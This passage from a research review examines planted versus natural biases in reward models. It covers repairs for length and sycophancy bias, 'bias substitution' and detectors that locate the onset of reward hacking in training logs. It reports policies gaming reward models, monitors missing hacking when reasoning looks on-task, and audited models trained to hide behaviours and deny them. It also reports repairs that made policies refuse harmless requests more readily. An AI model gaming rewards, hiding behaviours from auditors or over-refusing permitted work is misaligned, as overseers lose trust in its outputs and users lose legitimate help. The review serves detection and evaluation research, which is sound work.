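P_m is the distribution of scores in group m, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two whole distributions, including differences in spread. The unconditional repair compares all responses in one group with all responses in another. The conditional repair compares preferred responses only with preferred ones, and rejected responses only with rejected ones.

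The conditional penalty is the right one for a planted phrase. With an 80/20 placement, a perfect reward model that gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones averages 0.8 on responses with the phrase and 0.2 on those without. The unconditional penalty would push the model away from these correct scores. Among right answers, the perfect model gives 1 with or without the phrase, so the conditional penalty would not change its scores.

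The results fit this reasoning. After PPO, 92.67% of test prompts counted as sycophantic with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional repair, and 19.78% with the conditional one. The paper describes this measure in two ways, so it is unclear how often the repaired policies still wrote the sycophantic phrase. If a prompt counts only when all 50 sampled responses contain the phrase, a policy that writes it in 97% of its responses would score roughly 20%. If one response in 50 is enough, a policy that writes it in 0.4% of its responses would get the same score.

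For natural length bias, the paper gives only plots. Policies trained with the repair did better against the starting model than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, and a larger λ made the reward model rank shorter responses higher. These results show that the repair shifts the preference in the intended direction, but not whether it shifts it by the right amount. Even the conditional comparison can go wrong for length. Once we know which response won, the planted phrase gives no further information about quality, but longer winning responses may still be better than shorter ones. Equalising their scores would then remove a justified preference along with the bias.

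The same paper also tested the repairs on a natural bias, discrimination by age, race and gender. On a combined score where lower is better, the policy from the ordinary reward model got 0.121, the conditional repair 0.084 and the unconditional repair 0.058. The unconditional repair did better here, although it had done worse on the planted phrase. The conditional repair improved the combined score but made implicit gender bias worse, raising it from 0.181 to 0.264. The paper reports no uncertainty for these scores.

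A low bias score doesn't always mean that a repair succeeded, as the planted links between concepts and sentiment in reviews show:

| Reviews | Bias: no repair | Bias: unconditional | Bias: conditional | Accuracy: no repair | Accuracy: unconditional | Accuracy: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 70% | 98% | 99% |
| IMDB | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 74% | 88% | 58% |
| Amazon shoes | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 67% | 65% | 82% |

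(Each figure averages three concepts. Bias is the average size of the error towards one sentiment, and accuracy is for reviews that mention the concept.)

On the IMDB film reviews, the conditional repair cut the bias by two thirds, but the policy also became much worse at the task. That decline could itself explain the drop in bias, since a policy that guesses at random has none. Lamparth and colleagues think this run may have failed.

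### Removing the feature from the representation

Ng and colleagues change the reward model's input. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a list of numbers and reconstructs the text from them. Training lets some of the numbers depend on the spurious feature and pushes the rest to be statistically independent of it. A small reward model then scores responses using only the independent numbers. Ng and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this method keeps all the information that is independent of the feature.

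They tested it only on planted biases, varying how often the feature accompanied the right answer. The table gives each reward model's accuracy at its worst setting:

| Reward model | Planted phrase | Planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 47% | 31% |
| Chaoqi Wang and colleagues' repair | 54% | 34% |
| Ng and colleagues' repair | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The older repair barely helped here, although it had worked well on a similar planted concept in its own paper. Ng and colleagues used a much smaller reward model and their own version of the repair, so this isn't a fair test of it. But the result does show that a repair that works on one planted bias may not work even on another planted bias of the same kind.

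*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* limits how much information the reward model's internal state carries about the feature. While the reward model trains, a second network is trained to predict the feature (for example, which of the two responses is longer) from that state. The reward model's loss rises when these predictions succeed. If the internal state carries no information about the feature, the scores can't either, since the reward model computes them from that state. Unlike methods that remove only a linear correlation, this one can in principle remove a preference for medium-length answers over both short and long ones.

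Li and colleagues report that the method reduced length bias, format bias and planted sycophancy, and that policies trained on the repaired reward models did better on general benchmarks. However, the sycophancy test may have been easy, because their standard recipe seems to have planted little bias. The better benchmark scores don't show how much bias was removed, since a repair could improve a policy in general and still leave much of the bias in place.

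Making a reward model's choices fully independent of a feature reduces its accuracy whenever the feature correlates with quality. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs. A reward model whose choices are independent of length must pick the longer response half the time, so it gets at least 10% of pairs wrong. For a planted phrase that appears in the better response 80% of the time, it would get at least 30% of the altered training pairs wrong. On ordinary responses, the errors from ignoring the phrase disappear because the phrase no longer correlates with quality, but the errors from ignoring length remain because the link between length and quality is real.

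All three repairs also need someone to name the feature and label it in the training data. Ng and colleagues prove that a version of their repair could work without this, by using several labellers with different tastes and keeping only what they all care about. The proof assumes that no spurious feature influences every labeller. If all the labellers shared a bias, as they may well do for longer responses, the method would treat it as quality. Ng and colleagues haven't tested this version on text.

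### Repairs designed for natural biases

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They collect the model's final internal state h, a list of numbers, for responses with and without a feature. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p. They then remove the part of h that lies along p before the model computes its score:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

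Setting α = 1 removes the component completely. The direction for hedging comes from a single phrase, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", so it is a useful test of whether a repair can generalise from a fixed phrase to a natural bias. The repair did generalise to some extent. When the original and corrected reward models disagreed on ordinary responses in RewardBench 2, GPT-5.1 rated the corrected model's choices as expressing more uncertainty.

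The length correction also worked outside the mathematics questions used to build it. In the older DeBERTa model, the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalised padding in mathematics, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

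The right correction strength differs between models. Fein and colleagues also tried to remove a preference for the label "confidence: high", and measured the correlation between the confidence label a reward model preferred and whether the answer was right. At full strength, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, it stayed at 0.35 in Skywork-Llama-8B. In a model that already uses confidence labels sensibly, the direction being removed contains useful information as well as bias.

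This approach fails on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or making something else worse. The formula may explain this, because the amount that the correction takes off a score depends only on h's component along p. If agreeing with a right user and agreeing with a wrong user give the same component, both lose the same amount. A planted phrase avoids this problem because it is worthless whether the user is right or wrong.

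Another kind of sycophancy may be easier to remove. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a linear sycophancy score from a reward model's output and used the result to choose among comments on poems. With one reward model, choosing from more samples had made the comments more flattering, and the subtraction reversed this. The experiment didn't measure the quality of the chosen comments, so they may have been less flattering but no better.

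**Two-part reward models.** ODIN (Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one that is uncorrelated with it, and trains the policy only on the second. Like Zhang and colleagues' repair for format, it penalises the linear correlation between score and feature. In ODIN's own tests, it produced better policies than an ordinary reward model at the same response length. Two other groups found no benefit, although one compared responses of different lengths and the other's run may have failed. One of the two, Bu and colleagues (2025), got better results by adding the length output back with a weight that depends on the prompt. Their policy won 37% of comparisons with the unrepaired policy and lost 28%, which supports the view that some of a natural preference for length is worth keeping.

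**Reweighting the training data.** *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how each training pair affects a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates content from style, then reweights the pairs and retrains the model. Nobody has to name a feature. One side effect was a 44-point drop in accuracy on a set of safety questions in which style favours the right response. The reweighting had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the new model favoured short refusals of harmless requests more than before. RM-Bench was used both to set the target and to measure the result, and no policy was trained on the new model.

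### Bias substitution

A repair can thus remove one bias and leave the policy exploiting another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their definition, a repair reduces a reward's reliance on one spurious feature, and they judge it by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the repaired reward, with the same starting model and the same β. The outcome depends on what happens to the true reward and to the other spurious features:

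| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one of them changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The same repair can also fall into different cells depending on the data used to estimate the bias, such as labels from humans or from a language model. Overcorrection may occur because the repair was too strong, in which case a weaker version will help, or because the feature carried real information about quality, in which case even a weak version may do harm. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying several strengths to tell the two apart.

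The definition of "contaminated success" includes any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease. A repair for length that also made the policy less sycophantic would therefore count.

Whether removing a bias shifts optimisation pressure to other features depends on how training limits KL divergence. At a fixed β, removing the reward for one feature leaves independent features unchanged, just as adding a bonus does. But if developers cap the total KL divergence, the policy can move further towards whatever else the reward favours. Suppose that the proxy weights length, confidence and quality equally, and that all three vary independently by the same amount. Removing length then increases the policy's gains in both confidence and quality by 22%. Real training, with a limited number of steps, probably falls between these two cases.

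### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish a successful repair from a contaminated success, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set.

Their proof uses responses described by three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, the proxy is the sum of all three, and the repair removes length from the sum. In the test set, the three are uncorrelated. Everything a tester could measure there is then fixed, but the outcome still depends on the policy that developers start from. The table gives the effect of the repair at β = 1:

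| Length and confidence in the starting policy | Length and quality in the starting policy | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| Uncorrelated | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing a reward for length improves quality if the starting policy's longer answers tend to be worse, but lowers it if they tend to be better, because the reward had been raising quality by accident. The test set doesn't show which is the case because its responses didn't come from the starting policy. Confidence falls in the two middle rows, which most people wouldn't call substitution, but the proof doesn't depend on that fall. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by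 0.5 and quality would change exactly as before.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a fixed test can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with results under PPO. The argument also assumes that the test responses don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and β is known, a tester can reweight them by e^{r/β} to estimate what the optimal policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable under strong optimisation, when the policy favours responses that are rare in the sample.

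A test of two length repairs shows how this can happen with real reward models. One was Fein and colleagues' linear correction. The other, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, the curve method lowered the average pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037, which looks like a success. But among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones that matter for selection, the average correlation went up slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the results of choosing the best of 64 responses:

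| Reward model | Correlation within prompts: linear | Correlation within prompts: curve | Win rate: linear | Win rate: curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

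(Win rates are against responses chosen by the unrepaired reward model, adjusted for length, so 50% means no change.)

The linear correction did better on four of the five models. With the AllenAI model, it brought the correlation almost to zero but still produced worse choices, so even the within-prompt correlation doesn't predict the outcome. The comparison between the two repairs deserves some caution because Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers and ran the competing method at its default strength. The failure of their own repair on one model is more convincing than that comparison.

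### The length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues' main demonstration is the training run that subtracted c points per 100 tokens from Skywork-V2-8B's score. They tested the resulting policies on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open-ended answers, and asked for a stated confidence with each answer:

| Measure | Untrained | c = 0 | c = 4 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
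| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The runs with c = 0 look like the untrained model, so the penalty caused the damage. The size of the damage is uncertain. With four seeds, the 95% interval for accuracy at c = 8 is 29% to 52%. The effects at c = 4 are mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

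Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at c = 8 as harmful bias substitution. They reason that reward models score confident answers higher and that a length penalty discourages hedging, so the policy replaces length with confidence. But the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, and 15 of those came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Overcorrection could produce much the same results if a severe penalty taught the policy to leave out useful content along with its hedges.

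They didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers drove the change. They could have done so by using Fein and colleagues' correction to remove that preference and then repeating the run. If confidence still rose and accuracy still fell, substitution would be the wrong explanation. Whatever the explanation, someone who checked only response length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

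Other training runs support the same conclusion. Lamparth and colleagues cite one by Miao and colleagues (2025), in which a policy trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, apparently because it had become too ready to refuse requests. That study didn't compare its refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty.

### Thirty papers without the necessary evidence

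To show that a repair succeeded, researchers need to train or select with both the original and the repaired reward, then measure the true reward and the other spurious features in the resulting responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is enough to identify the outcome if the list of features is complete. None of the 30 papers on repairs that they checked contained such evidence.

The true reward fell in at least one setting in five of the papers, although the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-64 test above. Twelve others, including Chaoqi Wang and colleagues' paper, report better policies but don't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen, including those by Ng and colleagues and Li and colleagues, don't isolate the repair's effect on a policy's true reward. No paper in the survey measured whether the repaired policy had become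 more confident, the change that Lamparth and colleagues found in their runs.

This standard is demanding, and some of the twelve repairs may well have succeeded without meeting it. For a natural bias, it may be impossible to meet in full, because nobody has a complete list of the features that a reward model overrates or an exact measure of the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues accept this limit and suggest claiming only that there was no substitution among the features measured. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting models.

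Success on a planted phrase therefore shows only that the method can remove a feature of that form when someone names it or when it can be inferred from the data. The phrase is easy to label, has no value in any context and has few natural connections to other features. Without these advantages, each repair involves a problem that was absent from the planted test, such as deciding how much of the preference to keep or predicting what the policy will exploit next.

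Researchers could also use planted biases to test for the last of these problems. They could plant two correlated features, target only one with the repair, and train a policy to see whether it relies more on the other. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2023 study that did something similar with image classifiers and found that training a classifier to ignore one labelled shortcut made it rely more on a second, unlabelled one. None of the repairs for reward models described here has been tested this way.

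## Do planted biases give a fair test of detectors?

With planted biases, researchers can count how many a detector misses, which is almost impossible with natural ones. But so far they have mostly tested detectors on planted biases that are easier to find than many natural ones. The main test on training logs also didn't measure false alarms.

### Why misses are hard to count

With natural biases, researchers can find a detector's false alarms by checking everything it reports, but they can't find everything it missed, because they can't check everything it didn't report. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, had this problem when they looked for reward hacking in solutions to coding problems. They reviewed every case that any of their methods flagged and assumed that the rest were honest. This gave them a false positive rate for each method, but only a lower bound on how much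 hacking there was.

Researchers who search real reward models for biases can't tell how many they have missed. Atticus Wang and colleagues could test each of their 17 candidate biases in Skywork-V2-8B on new prompts, but nobody knows how many others the model has. A separate study by He and colleagues identified six suspected biases from 50 pairs of responses. A bias that affects 2% of pairs would be absent from a sample of that size 36% of the time.

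Two independent searches would give a rough estimate of the total number of biases. If each found ten biases and five were the same, the capture-recapture formula that ecologists use to count animals would give a total of 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. But two searches that rely on similar language models will probably find the same easy-to-find biases, which would make the estimate too low.

Planting a bias gives researchers a positive control, a case where they know there is something to find. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses such controls to test a method that looks for differences between individual users' preferences. When the method finds nothing in real data, either there are no such differences or the method missed them. The researchers therefore removed any existing preference along one direction in real response data, planted a known one and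 checked whether the method recovered it. Recovery shows that the method can work under those conditions, but it could still miss other kinds of preference.

### Testing the first step of a search

Atticus Wang and colleagues used the scores they had altered with a planted bonus to test the first step of their search, in which a language model proposes features from scored responses. Their instructions to the language model didn't mention reward models. Because they wanted features that people would dislike, they also reversed the scores, so that the language model looked for features of apparently bad responses.

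In one experiment, the researchers kept the bonus for openings such as "Sure" fixed and increased the noise. The language model still proposed a relevant feature when the bonus was very small compared with the noise. They infer that the model doesn't only propose features that separate high scores from low ones. It may partly list whatever stands out in the text. Running the same test with no bonus would show how often it proposes affirmative openings anyway. Such guesses do little harm in the full search, because later steps measure each proposed feature's effect on the score.

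The other experiment varied the share of sampled responses that had the planted feature. The language model found the feature most often when a moderate share had it, presumably because it needs examples both with and without the feature. But the different shares came from different combinations of feature and topic, so the features and topics may explain some of the pattern.

Each condition had only ten trials. If the language model finds a feature in all ten, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 72% to 100%. With eight successes the interval is 49% to 94%, and with five it is 24% to 76%. Ten trials can therefore tell a feature the model almost always finds from one it rarely finds, but not a success rate of 80% from one of 50%.

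Many of the natural candidates were much rarer than the features this step handles best. Eight of the 17 appeared in 2% or less of the sampled responses. Triple spaces appeared in almost none, and the search found them through revisions that the recall test didn't cover. The recall test supports Atticus Wang and colleagues' conclusion that their search probably missed no obvious and pervasive bias, but it doesn't show how many rare ones the search missed. A better test would be to plant a bonus for a feature that occurs in 1% of responses and run the whole search.

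### Finding the start of hacking in a training log

Xuekang Wang and colleagues instead have detectors read the log of a CHERRL training run and report the step at which hacking began. Their own detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, is a language model with tools for reading the log, running statistics and keeping track of hypotheses. For each response, it receives the training step, the prompt, the response, the rubric and the total score. The researchers hide the reference score, the bonus, the pattern matchers that measure the planted feature, and the onset.

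The agent compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and counts the suspected feature at steps in between. In one run, it noticed that late responses closed with "feel free", found where the phrase was spreading, and reported step 91, the exact reference onset. The comparison matters because a single polite closing line looks harmless. The counts at intermediate steps help the agent find when hacking began. During development, a version built on another model compared only the first and last checkpoints and reported the last one, step 631, when hacking had started at step 116.

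Xuekang Wang and colleagues compared two versions of their agent against Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which could read the same files and write its own scripts. They also tried simpler monitors, which judged three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing one step with another.

| Detector | Total error (steps) | Median error per run | Total distance outside the reference ranges | Runs missed |
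|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 6.5 | 11 | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 18.5 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 14.5 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 20.5 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 31.5 | 329 | 0 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 217 | 53 | 172 | 3 |
| Step-by-step monitor with scores | 300 | 74 | 255 | 3 |

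(Errors for the monitors cover only the three runs in which they raised an alarm.)

All of the agents did much better than giving the same answer for all six runs, which would be wrong by at least 964 steps in total. Their ranking is less certain. The first and third rows give the cleanest comparison between the specialised detector and a general one, Claude Code, because both use the same language model. The specialised detector's lead of 78 steps comes entirely from the "empower" run, where it was 16 steps late and Claude Code was 104. On the other five runs, Claude Code's total error was slightly smaller (94 steps against 104), although the specialised detector stayed closer to the reference ranges.

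The step-by-step monitors missed all three HealthBench runs, where the planted features were friendly or self-praising closing lines. They also read the policy's written reasoning, but this may not have helped much. Yan and Hewitt found that policies trained on misspecified rewards often keep reasoning about the stated task while their outputs violate it, so monitors that read the reasoning miss most of the hacking.

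These results measure only timing, but a developer who wants to repair a judge also needs to know the cause. On the HealthBench self-praise run, the second version of the detection agent gave an estimate one step away from the reference onset but named a format template as the cause. Claude Code with Sonnet was less accurate about timing overall, but in all six runs it described something recognisably like the planted feature.

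The detectors also worked with complete logs, after training had ended. During a live run, a detector has no later responses to compare with, so the test doesn't show how soon it would flag a problem. Researchers could find out by giving it the log one section at a time.

The scores in the log may also have contained a clue that a natural bias is unlikely to produce. The reference score can't exceed 1, so any total above 1 must include the planted bonus. Xuekang Wang and colleagues divided the scores by the highest in each run, but this doesn't remove the clue. If the highest total was 1.5, every rescaled score above 0.67 belongs to a response that earned the bonus. A detector could sort the responses by score and read the top ones. It's unclear whether any detector did this, and the monitors did no better when they received the scores.

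### Nobody tested the agents on clean logs

Each of the six logs contained hacking caused by exactly one planted bias, so a program that reported hacking in every log would have detected six out of six. The CHERRL paper does not test the detectors on a clean run in its main experiments or its appendices, even though the project had produced four candidates. Two were control runs without a planted bias, and two were runs in which the policy never learned to exploit one. The detection agent can finish without raising an alarm, but nobody has reported how often it does so on runs without hacking.

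Four logs would still be too few to estimate the agent's false alarm rate precisely. If the agent raised no alarms on any of the four, the true rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10% at the same confidence level would take 29 clean logs without an alarm.

Some of the errors in the six runs suggest what false alarms might look like. Claude Code with Haiku reported inflated length 302 steps before the onset of self-praise, and with Opus it reported padded formatting 180 steps before the onset of the planted format. Both detectors may have mistaken ordinary changes in style for hacking. Or they may have noticed the policy exploiting one of the judge's natural biases, which would make the alarms correct. Alarms in the control runs would be just as ambiguous, so people would have to examine each one there too.

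*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarm rates for language models that classify individual responses as hacking or clean. The rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3% at the same threshold. Even at the lowest rate, a monitor that judged 48 clean responses, as many as the step-by-step monitors sampled per run, would have a 66% chance of raising at least one false alarm if its errors were independent. CHERRL's monitors guarded against false alarms by looking for supporting evidence at later steps.

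A detector's accuracy on one kind of data may not carry over to another. The four strongest models in *RH-Detect* were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of multi-step tool use than on the others. The datasets differ in many ways, so tool use may not be the reason.

Matched controls are another way to test whether a detector responds to the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs five language models that have planted behaviours, including sycophancy and laziness, with control models. The researchers trained 5% of each model's parameters on examples of the behaviour, and in every pair the model with the planted behaviour showed more of it than its control. Without a control, an auditor would have to decide how much of the behaviour is suspicious.

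### Easier and harder to find than natural biases

Most of the planted features in these tests are things a program can count, such as section headers or the phrase "feel free", so an agent can test a guess about them with a few lines of code. Xuekang Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's successes mainly involve wording or templates that leave visible traces, and that detecting subtler hacking may need other methods.

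Detection is also easier when only one planted feature is spreading, because the detector can look for the point where that feature starts to increase rapidly. If length, lists and flattery all increased gradually at different times, there might be no single onset to find, and a detector could report one bias correctly while missing the other two.

Detectors may also start with a list of biases to check for. CHERRL's biases come from a published classification, and one of the agent's tools checks for signs of known kinds of reward hacking. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) goes further, with a detector that tests reward models for five biases: length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy and repetition. Such a detector could find every planted length bias but has no test for biases outside its list, such as a preference for invented quotations.

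The people who plant the biases often design the detector as well. Xuekang Wang and colleagues hid the answers from their agent, but they knew which biases they had planted, and this could have influenced which tools they built. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 language models, then had another language model investigate each one and guess its behaviour. They developed their tools on only 12 of the 56 models, which reduces the problem.

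The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Tools that helped with the easier models often made the investigator worse on the harder ones. A detector's success with one way of planting a bias may therefore be a poor guide to its success with another.

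Planting a bias can also leave traces inside a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly trained language models with those of the original models. Even on unrelated text, the differences often revealed what the training had been about. An agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only question the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect. Reward models with a planted phrase usually train on a mixture of altered and ordinary pairs, so they may show weaker traces. CHERRL's bonus comes from a separate judge and leaves no trace in the ordinary judge, so it is unsuitable for testing detectors that look inside a reward model.

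However, some planted biases are harder to find than natural ones. A rare planted phrase may not appear in a search's sample, whereas differences in length almost always do. The *AuditBench* models were also trained to deny their behaviour, which a reward model cannot do because it only outputs scores. A detector that misses a difficult planted bias may still find many natural ones.

*RH-Detect* already records whether each hack arose without instructions to hack or whether researchers deliberately elicited it. Comparing a detector's accuracy on these two groups, within the same kind of task, would show which group is harder to detect and how far success on artificial cases carries over to natural ones.
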